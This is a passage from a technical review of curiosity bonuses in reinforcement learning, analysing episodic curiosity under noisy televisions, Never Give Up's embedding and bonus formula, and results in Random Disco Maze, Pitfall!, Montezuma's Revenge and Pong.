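The strength of this clue depends on how often the agent presses. The offline network trains on recordings of random actions, in which the agent presses on one step in ten because it has ten actions to choose from. If gaps of one to five steps are equally common among the "near" pairs, the pattern has changed in about 26% of them, compared with at least 93% of pairs more than 25 steps apart. A changed pattern is therefore nearly four times as common in "far" pairs. Given equal numbers of both, a network that used only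 the television image would put the probability of "near", C, at about 0.2 after a press. That would give the agent a bonus of about +0.009, or 60% of the maximum.

The network also receives the other three quarters of the view. If the agent presses while standing still, these don't change, which is strong evidence that little time has passed. The recordings also contain many "near" pairs with a press in between, from which the network can learn to rely more on the maze than on the television. A press should therefore have only a partial effect, which should be greatest when the view of the maze doesn't clearly show how much time has passed, for example while the agent is turning.

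The distance argument still holds for true distance, since a press is one step. But the network estimates elapsed time from observations, and here the agent controls part of what they show.

This mechanism could also explain why the button hurt ECO more than offline EC. The offline network learned only from random behaviour, whereas ECO's network keeps learning from the current policy's experience, so what it learns about a changed pattern depends on how often that policy presses the button. Suppose the policy has learned to press only once in 100 steps. The pattern then changes in about 3% of "near" pairs, but in about 95% of pairs 300 steps apart. Because a change is some 30 times as common among the distant pairs, the network learns to treat a single press as evidence that two observations are far apart.

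That would make pressing more rewarding, so the policy would press more often. If it pressed on every second step, the pattern would change in about 80% of "near" pairs too, and the clue would be nearly useless after the next retraining. Pressing would then lose its reward and become rarer, which would restore the clue. ECO could alternate between frequent and rare pressing or settle somewhere in between, but training would not permanently discourage it from pressing the button.

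The agent's score can suffer even if it spends little time at the button. If the score were proportional to the time spent travelling, ECO would have to waste about half of the episode to lose half of its score, but Savinov and colleagues write that their videos show agents still exploring the maze reasonably well. Occasional presses could make an old corridor look new, so that the agent earns a bonus for walking down it again. They could also fill the 200 memory slots with copies of one place under different pictures, displacing places the agent visited earlier. Savinov and colleagues published no count of presses, so we can't tell from the scores whether the agent lost more to wasted time or to these effects on its memory.

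The results with pictures fit the mechanism less neatly, although ECO's scores on "Very Sparse" do fall steadily as the set grows from 3 pictures to 30 and then to endless static. In a larger set, a picture seldom repeats by chance, so a repeat is better evidence of "near". Using the 90th percentile should strengthen this effect. With 3 pictures, each appears in about a third of the memory, but with 30, each appears in about 3%, too little to affect the 90th percentile. A network that relied only on the picture would therefore rate nearly every press as new, even after the agent had seen all 30.

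Offline EC, however, did worse with 30 pictures (7.4) than with controllable static (11.3). Perhaps two patterns of static look much alike to an image network, while a change from one animal to another is obvious. If so, the offline network would have failed to detect part of the clue under "Noise Action", while ECO's network, which is retrained repeatedly, might have detected it.

An experimenter could settle the matter by replacing the television corner with random content in every training pair. The corner would then carry no information about time, and the network should learn to ignore it, as it did under "Noise". If ECO's score with the button then rose to about 26, the clue caused the low score. If it stayed near 12, something else did, perhaps the additional action.

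### The objection that the memory starts out thin

Hou and colleagues, who reward an agent for improvements in its predictions, object to all bonuses that measure novelty by similarity to an episodic memory, and they name Savinov and colleagues' method as an example. They argue that such a bonus gives too much reward to random and uninformative states until the memory is diverse enough, so the agent wastes many samples on them.

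Savinov and Lillicrap's memory argument for a television with a limited number of channels applies only once the shows are in memory, so it implies that the agent can be distracted before then. They also claimed only partial protection, describing their method as "less prone" to instant gratification. The early phase is short if the agent has to see each show only once, since going through 30 channels takes about 120 presses, or 7% of a DMLab episode. The objection is stronger for endless static, which never ends up in memory.

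It is weaker against a bonus that measures steps accurately. If the network correctly judges that a new channel is one step from the previous view, it needs only one stored image of that view. With the 90th percentile, having few stored images even helps. Suppose one stored image is clearly near, with a score of 1, and the others are clearly far, with scores of 0. With five stored images, the usual interpolation gives C = 0.6, which means a penalty. With 20, one near image has no effect, and three are needed to raise C above 0.5. The agent is therefore better protected from a nearby novelty at the start of an episode than later.

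Hou and colleagues make their objection in a review of related work and report no experiment that varies how much is in memory. Savinov and colleagues varied the capacity of their agents' memory, but in a test without a television. Agents with room for 100 images scored 19.4 on "Very Sparse", compared with 24.7 for 200 images and 23.8 for 500. But the memory starts every episode empty whatever its capacity, so these results don't answer the objection either.

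Hou and colleagues tested a bonus related to the reachability method, but not the reachability method itself. The bonus, ETD, comes from *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* and rewards the agent for its distance from the nearest state in memory.

Their simplest test uses images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 is always followed by the same picture, while a picture of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Their own bonus fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps, but ETD still gave a larger bonus for the random one. The result counts against ETD, but it fits the thin-memory explanation poorly, because the gap should then have closed with more experience. The test also has no paths to travel, so there is little travelling distance to measure.

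The second test is closer to the DMLab experiments. Agents explored a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states and no task reward, in three versions:

- In the plain version, ETD covered the most ground, with 1,276 states.
- In the second, a wall in the middle room showed static that changed at every step. Hou and colleagues' method led with 1,434 states.
- In the third, choosing to stand idle replaced the agent's whole view with a random photograph. Their method led again, with 1,340.

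Hou and colleagues report that all the other methods covered less of the maze when noise was added, particularly when an action triggered it. ECO's scores fell in the same order, though the two studies came from different laboratories and used different measures of distance.

A nearly empty memory is unlikely to be the cause here either. The agents had ten episodes of 50,000 steps each, so an episodic memory would have been nearly empty for only a tiny part of the experiment. To explain the loss under action-triggered noise, Hou and colleagues point to the visual complexity of the photographs, which a similarity-based method needs a lot of data to handle. That is a problem with the learned representation, and a fuller memory would not solve it.

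In their third test, an agent drives an underpowered car in a valley. They added a control that, when set above zero, freezes the car and returns random numbers instead of its position and speed. Coverage of the possible states fell from 82% to 54% for ETD, from 77% to 67% for their own method, and from 91% to 13% for an ICM-style prediction-error bonus. Some of this loss has nothing to do with curiosity, because an agent that sets the new control at random, equally often above and below zero, spends half its time frozen.

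These experiments support a narrower criticism than the one Hou and colleagues make. Noise that the agent can trigger harms distance-based bonuses, though much less than it harms bonuses based on prediction error. No experiment has yet shown that the harm occurs because the memory still holds too few observations.

### Later tests with other bonuses

Nobody appears to have rerun the DMLab television tasks. The closest recent test of an episodic bonus is by Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*. They added action-dependent noise to three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and E3B fell to almost no successes on all three, as did RND and ICM. The methods that kept working rewarded the agent for disagreement among several predictive models, which fades for pure noise because all the models settle on the same average.

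This result is weak evidence about reachability. E3B does not estimate how many steps apart two states are, and these agents trained inside a learned model of the environment, on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, so the bonus could compare a state only with the few imagined states before it. Joseph and colleagues give this short memory as the reason E3B came last of all the methods over their twelve tasks, some of which had no noise. They did not vary the length of the sequences, so their experiment cannot show how much a longer memory would have helped against the noise.

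Joseph and colleagues also found an exception, for which they have no clear explanation. On a puzzle in which a robot presses buttons that switch their neighbours, a combination of E3B and model disagreement covered more configurations with the noise than without it, and more than any other method tested there.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its curiosity bonus uses representations learned from how states follow one another in time, and the agent still covered every state in a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region. But the noise was tied to a location on the map, so the test is closer to "Noise" than to "Noise Action", and ECO also performed well in "Noise".

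Presses have been counted for another kind of bonus. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) put agents in a random 3D maze with four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward and watch television. Watching showed the agent a fresh image of white noise. They compared RND with a version that also stores past prediction errors and gives a bonus only for errors of an unfamiliar kind. Both versions gave their highest bonuses for the noise, but the agent with the memory watched less often and scored about 25% more. Its average return was about 0.9, slightly above the 0.85 for plain PPO, which no other agent with a bonus beat.

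## Never Give Up in a maze whose walls change colour

Savinov and colleagues trained a comparator network to judge whether two images lay within a few steps of each other. Never Give Up (NGU), a bonus from Badia and colleagues, instead uses the Euclidean distance between embeddings, so its usefulness depends on the embedding network. They tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step. With a trained embedding, the agent searched the maze. With a random one, it could earn as much bonus by moving back and forth between two squares as by searching.

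### How ten stored observations become a bonus

NGU trains its embedding network by inverse dynamics, as ICM does, using a small classifier that predicts the action from two successive embeddings. Badia and colleagues call the embedding a "controllable state". In a busy city, for example, it should leave out pedestrians and cars, which would otherwise produce new states even if the agent did nothing. NGU has no forward model because it uses the embeddings only to compare the current state with earlier ones.

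At every step of an episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It embeds the current observation and finds the 10 nearest embeddings in the episodic memory.
2. It calculates the squared distance to each of them and uses these to update a running average of such squared distances.
3. It divides each squared distance by the running average.
4. It subtracts a cut-off of 0.008, called the cluster distance, from each result and sets any negative result to 0.
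5. It turns each resulting number x into a similarity, ε/(x + ε), where ε is a small constant. This function is the kernel.
6. It adds up the ten similarities, takes the square root and adds 0.001. The result is s.
7. It gives the agent a bonus of 1/s, or 0 if s is above 8.
8. It adds the current embedding to the memory.

The sum of the similarities is a pseudo-count, which replaces the number of visits N in the bonus 1/√N. An exact match adds 1 to this count, and a distant memory adds almost nothing. The 0.001 in step 6 keeps the bonus finite when nothing in memory is similar.

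The division in step 3 adjusts for differences between tasks in the typical distance between embeddings. After the division, a value of 1 means a memory is as far away as the nearest neighbours usually are. The cut-off applies to squared distances, so an embedding counts as an exact match if it lies within about 9% of the usual distance (√0.008 ≈ 0.09).

Badia and colleagues give ε as 0.001 in their main text, but their appendix lists 0.0001 for Atari games and 0.01 for the maze. The formula gives these bonuses:

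| The ten nearest memories | Bonus with ε = 0.001 | Bonus with ε = 0.01 (maze) |
|---|---|---|
| All exact matches | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One exact match, nine at the usual distance | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| All at 10% of the usual distance | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| All at 20% of the usual distance | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| All at the usual distance | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| All at twice the usual distance | 19.6 | 6.3 |

With ε at 0.001, an agent that stays in one place earns 0.32 per step if its observations have no noise. If noise puts each new embedding at the usual distance from its neighbours, the agent earns 9.9 per step, about 30 times as much. The ratio is about 10 with the maze setting of ε and nearly 100 with the Atari setting.

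A single exact match cuts the bonus from 9.9 to about 1. NGU therefore detects a revisit immediately, but one false match can also make it miss a new place. Episodic curiosity uses a 90th percentile, so it is much slower to classify a place as known.

After ten matches the bonus stops falling, because the algorithm uses only ten neighbours. The limit of 8 in step 7, which seems intended to cut the bonus to zero in very familiar places, has no effect with the published constants. With ten neighbours, s cannot exceed √10 + 0.001, or about 3.16, and reaching 8 would take 64 exact matches. An agent that stands still therefore keeps earning 0.32 per step for the rest of the episode.

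The full method also multiplies this episodic bonus by a lifelong factor between 1 and 5, based on RND.

### Random Disco Maze

Badia and colleagues built a test environment called Random Disco Maze, a grid of 21 by 21 squares that the agent sees in full. Each episode has a new maze. The agent moves one square left, right, up or down at each step, and the episode ends if it steps into a wall. At every step, each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random. Badia and colleagues gave the agents no task reward and measured the share of positions in the maze that the agents visited.

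"Never Give Up" compared the NGU agent with a version whose embedding network kept its random initial weights, and with an agent that used RND. The NGU agent learned to explore any maze it was given, much like a depth-first search. It followed a branch as far as it could, then backtracked, often a few dozen steps, to reach a part it had not yet seen.

The other two agents learned to avoid the walls but farmed novelty rewards instead of exploring. Badia and colleagues explain that for these agents "staying alive is enough", since stepping back and forth between two squares produces a new state every time.

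The random embedding fails because the walls change far more of the picture than the agent's movement does. If half of the 441 squares are walls, about 220 squares take a random colour at each step, and on average 176 of them differ from the step before. The agent's move changes two squares. Two pictures of the maze therefore differ in about 176 squares if the agent is in the same place in both, and in about 178 if it is not. Nothing in a random network gives those two squares more weight, so a position the agent has already visited looks about as new as one it has not.

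A fuller memory would not help either. The number of possible colour patterns has more than 150 digits, so the agent will never see one twice, and the problem would last for the whole episode. The objection by Hou and colleagues, by contrast, concerns a memory that is still sparse.

Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and uses the maze setting of ε. With an embedding that records only position, an agent shuttling between two squares would collect a total novelty reward of about 170, while an agent that visited 200 new squares and spent the other 300 steps revisiting them would collect about 900. With an embedding that records mainly wall colours, both agents would collect about 1,600. Exploring then earns nothing extra and is riskier, because a wrong turn in an unfamiliar corridor ends the episode.

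The same figures may explain why the trained agent searched depth-first. The reward per step is about 3.2 on new ground and about 1 on ground crossed for the second time, while shuttling soon yields only 0.32. Walking back from a dead end therefore earns more reward than waiting there, even before the agent reaches the next unexplored turning. Finishing one branch before starting another also limits walking over old ground.

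Random embeddings are not always this harmful. Savinov and colleagues' agents explored well with a random embedding because their trained comparator could learn which differences mattered, but NGU has no comparator. Burda and colleagues found that agents given only a prediction-error bonus scored higher than random play in 70% of the Atari games when they used random features, and in 75% when they used inverse-dynamics features. Burda and colleagues suggest that many popular video-game tests may be less visually complicated than researchers assume. In Random Disco Maze, by contrast, nearly everything that changes on screen is irrelevant.

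*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023) introduced RECODE, a successor to NGU that groups similar embeddings into clusters and keeps them for thousands of episodes. The researchers tested it in a version of the maze with a fixed starting point, a goal and a limit of 500 steps. The clusters at first bunched around the start and later spread evenly over the maze, and the agent found the goal after 50 to 60 million steps. The memory had evidently filled with positions rather than colour patterns.

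### What inverse dynamics filters out, and what it may keep

The flashing walls are an easy case for inverse dynamics because the agent has no influence on them. *Never Give Up* does not test noise that the agent can trigger. According to *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), earlier studies showed that this kind of embedding can learn to ignore purely random noise, but it may fail to ignore noise that the agent's own actions trigger. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that E3B, which replaces the nearest neighbours with an elliptical formula, also takes its features from an inverse dynamics model, so the same concern applies to it.

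There is good evidence that the filter works on noise the agent can't control. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder on images of two dots, one that the action controlled and one that moved at random. The embedding had 64 dimensions, but after training only two directions carried significant variance. That matches the two coordinates of the controlled dot, and the encoder ignored the random dot.

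Ivashkov and colleagues also trained their encoder to make the next embedding predictable, so storing the random dot would have raised its training loss. NGU trains its embedding only to predict actions. Storing noise doesn't improve those predictions, but the training does little to remove noise that doesn't harm them. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding may contain other information as long as the classifier can easily ignore it.

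In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they found that the embedding contained information about which room the player was in, even though this isn't needed to predict the player's action. A linear classifier trained on the embedding got the room wrong only slightly more than 20% of the time, compared with 96% for guessing. This information is useful because a new room should count as new, but noise could also remain in the embedding in the same way.

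Surplus noise is a bigger problem for the bonus than for the classifier, because the classifier can give a noisy coordinate no weight, while the geometric distance counts all coordinates equally. The embedding could therefore allow perfect action predictions and still jitter when nothing relevant has changed. According to the table, with ε at 0.001, jitter of 20% of the usual distance would raise the bonus for standing still from 0.32 to 1.8.

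The inverse-dynamics embedding seems to have filtered out white noise in practice. Saade and colleagues attached a block of white noise to every image in *Montezuma's Revenge* and compared NGU with RECODE, both using the same kind of one-step inverse-dynamics embedding. NGU did much worse with the noise than without it, while RECODE's average score held up, although its results varied more between runs. Saade and colleagues attribute NGU's drop to the RND factor, which takes the raw image as input. The comparison doesn't isolate that factor, because RECODE also has a different memory. But if the noise had corrupted the embedding, RECODE would have done worse too.

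A television with a remote control is a harder test. In Burda and colleagues' maze, one slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites this result as evidence that inverse-dynamics features are vulnerable to noise that depends on actions. However, the agents in that maze received a prediction-error bonus, so the result shows a weakness in the embedding but doesn't show how much reward an NGU agent would receive from the television.

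Whether the embedding has to store the channel may depend on the agent's other actions. If every other action visibly moves the agent, the classifier can recognise a button press by the lack of movement and ignore the screen. In Burda and colleagues' maze, however, the agent could also do nothing. Only the change of picture distinguished a press from this idle action, so the embedding had to register the change. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by removing the idle action.

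If the embedding does encode the channel, NGU's formula limits the reward the agent can earn from a small set of pictures. Suppose the channels lie at the usual distance from one another and ε is 0.001. If each of 30 channels comes up ten times, the agent earns about 440 from the 300 presses, or 1.5 per press, and 0.32 for each later press. It earns 9.9 per step in new places, so exploring is much more rewarding than watching the television. If every press brings up a new pattern of static, though, the agent can earn 9.9 per press until the episode ends. By this estimate, NGU has the protection that Savinov and Lillicrap described for a television with a limited number of channels, but none against endless controllable noise.

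The embedding can also pick up noise that the agent doesn't control. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that a biased policy may create distractors that are correlated with the agent's actions. If an agent has learned to turn left whenever a light is red, for example, the light's colour helps the classifier predict the action, even though the agent can't change the colour. NGU trains its embedding on data from its own policies, so it could learn such correlations. In Random Disco Maze, if an agent reacted to wall colours, those colours would help predict its actions, so the embedding could learn to encode them.

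### Effects that take longer than one step

Inverse dynamics can also discard too much. Badia and colleagues mention that in some environments an action's consequences may take more than two consecutive steps to appear. If an agent pulls a lever and a door opens ten steps later, the images just before and after the pull don't show the door moving. When the door does open, that change doesn't help predict the action the agent is taking at the time. The training task therefore doesn't particularly require the embedding to record whether the door is open, and NGU may give little bonus for opening it.

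Saade and colleagues argue more generally that a network can often predict a single action from a small local detail, such as how one object has shifted between two images, without learning much about the layout of the environment. They therefore train the embedding on longer sequences. For each step in a sequence, a transformer receives either the observation's embedding or the action, but not both. It must infer the missing information from the context before a classifier predicts the action.

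Replacing NGU's one-step embedding with this one significantly improved NGU's results on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight exploration tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The agent sees only part of its surroundings in these tasks, so two successive images often leave out things it needs to remember. RECODE still outperformed NGU with either embedding, so the embedding was not NGU's only limitation there.

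Longer sequences also help with a flaw that exists even without noise or delays. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) describes six states in a ring, with one action for moving forwards and one for moving backwards. Suppose the encoder gives opposite states the same embedding, leaving only three embeddings, A, B and C. A forward move always leads from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, and a backward move does the reverse. The classifier can therefore predict every action without error, even though the encoder doesn't distinguish opposite states. If an NGU agent walked round the ring, the embeddings of the last three states would already be in its memory, and it would receive about a tenth of the bonus it should for reaching them.

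The same shortcut exists in Random Disco Maze. An encoder could divide the agent's row and column numbers by three and keep only the remainders. The nine resulting embeddings would be enough to identify every move in the maze. The trained agent could hardly have searched the maze so thoroughly with such an embedding, so the network probably did not learn this shortcut. The ring shows what the training task allows, which may differ from what networks usually learn.

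One remedy is to show the model two observations several steps apart and have it predict the first action on the way from one to the other. But *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) proves that this can fail to learn a correct encoder if the environment's dynamics are periodic, however many steps separate the observations. Random Disco Maze is periodic because, if its squares were coloured like a chessboard, every move would take the agent to a square of the other colour. The paper proposes adding a loss for predicting the next embedding, much like the one Ivashkov and colleagues used.

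*Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) found that, in randomly generated mazes, an inverse-prediction loss separated the agent's position from its surroundings less cleanly than a forward-prediction loss did. With the inverse loss, the network could give different codes to the same position. This may matter less for an episodic bonus than for a lifelong one. If the codes differ because the walls differ, the difference is constant within an episode, and NGU only compares positions from the same episode.

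Training an inverse dynamics model also requires a record of the action the environment actually carried out. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, used NGU's bonus in a later agent, MEME, and tested it with "sticky actions", where the game ignores the agent's choice on some steps. The average score fell slightly. They attribute this to the embedding's training data, which recorded the chosen action even when the game had ignored it. They expect that recording the executed action instead would recover most of the lost score, but they did not test this.

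### Standing still while the average shrinks

NGU scales each distance by a running average of recent distances, which could cause another problem that none of these experiments tested. If an agent stands still, those distances shrink, and so does the average. Tiny fluctuations in the embedding could then look like normal movement.

Suppose the embedding jitters by 5% of the distance that is usual when the agent is travelling. At first this is below the cut-off, which is about 9% of the running average distance, so every embedding counts as an exact match and the agent earns 0.32 per step. But as the average falls, the cut-off falls with it. Once the average has fallen to the size of the jitter, the jitter counts as a normal distance, and with ε at 0.001 the agent earns 9.9 per step while doing nothing.

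How soon this could happen depends on how the algorithm computes the average, which Badia and colleagues do not specify. With a plain average that restarted each episode, an agent that travelled for 100 steps and then stopped would need to stand still for about 220 steps before the jitter passed the cut-off. If the average covered all of training, one pause would barely change it, but a policy that had learned to pause often could still lower it.

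In RECODE, Saade and colleagues replace NGU's running average with one that gives more weight to recent distances, because the scale of the distances drifts as the policy and the embedding change during training. The new average would presumably also adjust sooner when an agent stops moving, but all of RECODE's parallel agents share one memory, so a single idle agent should have less influence.

A smaller average also raises the bonus for real novelty, which limits the damage. In the example, a new place at the old usual distance is now 20 times as far away as the jitter and earns a bonus of about 167. Moving on still earns 17 times as much as standing still, down from 31 times before the average shrank. An agent that knows how to reach new places would still have a strong incentive to go there.

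The change would matter more when the agent also receives a task reward. Badia and colleagues usually multiply the bonus by a weight of at most 0.3. At a weight of 0.3, the reward for standing still would rise from about 0.1 to 3 per step, so an agent could collect more reward by standing still than by doing a task that gives 1 point every few steps.

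## Never Give Up in Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge

In an Atari game, unlike in Random Disco Maze, the agent can score points and meets the same rooms in every episode. For such games, NGU adds a lifelong factor based on RND, which favours places the agent has rarely visited in all its training, and a family of policies, which lets the agent play with the bonus switched off.

### A factor that can only raise the bonus

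At each step, the algorithm takes RND's error on the current image, subtracts the running average of these errors, divides by their running standard deviation and adds 1. It clips the result to between 1 and 5 and multiplies the episodic bonus by it. An average error leaves the bonus unchanged, while an error four standard deviations above average multiplies it by five.

Badia and colleagues expect the lifelong novelty factor to lose its influence as the agent becomes familiar with the game. Because the factor's lower limit is 1 rather than 0, the agent still receives the whole episodic bonus, however long it has trained.

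The upper limit stops the factor from overriding the episodic memory. With the Atari settings, the episodic formula gives a reward of about 30 per step in new places and 0.32 in a place with ten exact matches in memory. Multiplying by five raises the reward in the familiar place to only 1.6. The factor therefore matters mainly when the agent chooses between places that are equally new within the episode, such as two exits from a room, one of which it has used thousands of times in earlier episodes.

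Because the bonus is permanent, Badia and colleagues train 32 policies at once. The bonus weight ranges from 0 for the first policy to 0.3 for the last, and most of the weights are near one end or the other. A single neural network represents all 32 policies and takes the policy's number as an input, so what it learns from exploring can also help the policy that plays only for points. The discount factor also varies, from 0.997 at weight zero to 0.99 at weight 0.3, so the exploring policies give less weight to distant rewards. The published scores come from the policy with weight zero.

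### Opposite results in two games

Badia and colleagues also trained a simpler agent with a single policy and a fixed bonus weight, and ran both agents with and without the RND factor. *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!* are standard tests of exploration. In *Pitfall!*, the player looks for treasure while running through a jungle of separate screens, which researchers call rooms. Each agent trained on 35 billion frames. The table gives average scores and the spread over three runs.

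| Agent | *Pitfall!* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −3.5 ± 1.2 | 2,300 ± 400 |
| RND bonus alone | −0.5 ± 0.3 | 10,400 ± 1,200 |
| One policy, episodic bonus alone | 15,200 ± 9,400 | 3,000 ± 0 |
| One policy, episodic bonus × RND factor | 9,400 ± 2,200 | 8,700 ± 1,200 |
| 32 policies, episodic bonus alone | 7,700 ± 900 | 3,000 ± 0 |
| 32 policies, episodic bonus × RND factor | 8,400 ± 4,500 | 10,400 ± 1,600 |

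RND alone is enough for a high score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it doesn't score above zero in *Pitfall!*. NGU was the first method to score above zero there without human demonstrations or hand-made features. Its 32-policy agent visited an average of 46 rooms per episode in *Pitfall!* and crossed 14 of them before its first reward.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND factor clearly helps. Without it, both versions of NGU stopped at about 3,000 points, with almost no variation between runs. The episodic bonus alone rewards the agent little more for entering a room it has never visited than for entering a well-known one near the start, and the RND factor widens that difference.

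The harm in *Pitfall!* is much less certain. The single-policy agent did better without the factor, but its average of 15,200 has a spread of 9,400. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gap of 5,800 points is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce with three runs. With 32 policies, the agent with the factor finished slightly ahead. Badia and colleagues report that the factor slowed learning in *Pitfall!* for both versions, and that raising its upper limit from 5 to 10 slightly lowered the score. These last two results also suggest harm, but the evidence is weak.

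### Three guesses about Pitfall!

Badia and colleagues offer three conjectures about why the RND factor did not help in *Pitfall!*.

Many rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, and RND computes its prediction error from the image alone. If a new room looks like one the agent has often visited, the error is small and the factor that multiplies the episodic reward stays near 1. Rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* are easier to tell apart, so entering a new one can raise the factor sharply.

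This would explain why RND doesn't help, but not why it would hurt. The episodic embedding also comes from the image, so rooms that look alike should reduce the episodic bonus with or without RND. Yet the agent without RND scored at least as well as the agent with it.

Another conjecture concerns the on-screen timer, which counts down from twenty minutes. If it changes once a second, an agent that stays in one room can see up to 1,200 different readings, and each can combine with every position in the room. RND receives each combination as a different image. The step counter on MiniHack's screen poses the same problem.

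The timer, which the agent's actions don't change, should affect the two parts of NGU differently. Saade and colleagues use it as an example of what inverse-dynamics training filters out of the embedding, but RND has no such filter.

Even so, the timer probably can't make waiting more attractive than exploring. It runs at the same speed whatever the agent does, so an unfamiliar reading raises the factor for every action. If the embedding ignores the timer, an agent waiting in a familiar spot earns at most 1.6 per step, far below the 30 for reaching a new place. The timer is more likely to do harm by causing errors that hide the differences between familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The factor would then add noise to the bonus without guiding exploration.

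The remaining conjecture is that RND attracts the agent to danger. Burda and colleagues observed that agents trained with RND often keep interacting with dangerous objects instead of exploring further. A plausible reason is that agents seldom survive these encounters for long, so the training data contain few images of them and RND's prediction error stays high. *Pitfall!* has many hazards in every room, and an agent that keeps interacting with them loses the chance to explore the rest of the jungle.

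Look-alike rooms and the timer cause opposite problems of representation. Different places produce nearly the same image when rooms look alike, whereas the timer makes a single place produce many images. The agent's attraction to danger is a different kind of problem. Near misses may in fact be rare, as the RND bonus implies, so the agent would still receive a bonus for them even with a perfect representation.

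No experiment separates the three. Covering the timer with a black rectangle would test its effect directly, but Badia and colleagues do not report trying this. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they replaced the learned embedding with hand-made features for the player's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held. That agent averaged close to 15,000 points, compared with 8,700 for the learned embedding, but it also kept its memory for several episodes at a time, so the features may not account for the whole gain. Hand-made features could also have distinguished identical-looking rooms in *Pitfall!* and removed the timer from the episodic comparison, but they ran this test only in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

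Two later methods did well in *Pitfall!*, and one of them, RECODE, was the first agent to reach the game's end screen. RECODE, the successor to NGU by Saade and colleagues, still compares the present with past episodes, but uses inverse-dynamics embeddings instead of RND. This suggests that lifelong novelty can be useful in *Pitfall!* if the representation leaves out the timer. However, RECODE also changed the memory and the bonus formula, so its success can't be credited to the representation alone.

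In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) kept RND but did not train an agent to seek its reward. Their method runs many copies of the game with random actions for a few steps at a time. It then restarts the dead copies from the surviving copy with the most points, using RND's error to break ties. A separate stage then trains a policy on the paths this search found. The resulting policies set new records in *Pitfall!* and *Montezuma's Revenge* for methods without game-specific knowledge.

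RND's errors can therefore guide exploration in *Pitfall!*. In this search, a fatal encounter wastes only a few steps of one copy, so an attraction to danger would do little harm, which fits the third conjecture. But the search differs from NGU in many other ways, so the result cannot show whether the danger or the timer was the greater problem for NGU.

### What a permanent bonus costs

Keeping the bonus on can lower an agent's score in a game that needs little exploration, such as *Pong*. The final score in *Pong* is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. An agent with no bonus scored 20.9. The single-policy NGU agent scored −9.4 ± 2.6, while the 32-policy agent scored 19.6 ± 0.1 using the policy that gives the bonus zero weight.

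The published constants suggest that this happens because the novelty reward far outweighs the reward for winning. At a weight of 0.3, the agent earns about 0.1 per step even when everything it sees is familiar. It acts 15 times a second, so in less than a second it collects as much as it would for winning a point. An unfamiliar arrangement of ball and bats can earn it about 9 in one step.

Three other results point to the bonus as the cause:

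- The 32-policy agent scored −8.4 when Badia and colleagues trained it with no task reward at all. The single-policy agent did no better, although it did receive the points.
- When they ran the normal 32-policy agent with its weight-0.3 policy, it scored −9.7. The network was the same one that scored 19.6 at weight zero.
- The single-policy agent without the RND factor scored −8.1, so the lifelong part was not to blame.

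A permanent bonus lowers the score less, and can even raise it, when the behaviour it rewards also wins points. In *Breakout*, where the player has to keep a ball in play, the single-policy agent scored 864, slightly more than the 838 of an agent with no bonus. Badia and colleagues found that even an agent with no task reward did well there, because it learned to survive by exploring. In the puzzle game *Q\*bert*, the single-policy agent scored about 685,000, compared with about 416,000 for the agent with no bonus.

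A policy that gives the novelty bonus zero weight can still be harmed by it. In *Surround*, a game in which two players try to trap each other, the agent with no bonus scored 9.8, while NGU's weight-zero policy scored −9.6. All 32 of NGU's policies share one network, and Badia and colleagues suggest that sharing works badly when the best way to explore is nearly the opposite of the best way to win.

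### From Atari records to a simulated fly

A largely overlapping team at DeepMind addressed this problem a few months later in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). The new agent kept NGU's bonus, including the limits of 1 and 5, but used separate networks to estimate future task reward and future bonus. NGU had given every policy the same amount of practice, whether or not it was useful. Agent57 added a controller that chooses which policy to run in each episode based on the points each has recently earned. It scored 8.8 in *Surround* and was the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games in the usual Atari test set.

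Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. MEME, the 2022 agent by Kapturowski and colleagues, needed 390 million, 200 times fewer. It kept the limit of 5 on the RND factor and used 16 policies, with a maximum intrinsic reward weight of 0.1. It was faster because of changes to the learning algorithm and the network, not because of a new bonus.

MEME's scores on *Pitfall!* still varied widely between runs. After a billion frames, it averaged 46,700 points, with a spread of 30,500 over six runs. With sticky actions, it averaged 7,800, with a spread of 16,800 over five runs. One run of about 38,000 and four of a few hundred would give almost exactly these figures. Because the average is above the human score of 6,500, *Pitfall!* counts as one of the 57 games that MEME mastered with sticky actions, even though most of the runs may have found almost no reward.

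NGU has a mixed record outside Atari. It did poorly in the MiniGrid comparison in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), which suggests its bonus may be too closely tailored to Atari games.

*Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) used only the episodic bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for several agents that chase another across a small arena. It left out RND and the family of policies to save computation. Over 15 runs, the pursuers earned moderately higher returns than agents without a bonus, especially when they learned from one another's experience. The paper also tested treating a state as old for every pursuer once a set number of them had visited it. This worked about as well as separate novelty when that number was one, and worse when it was two or three.

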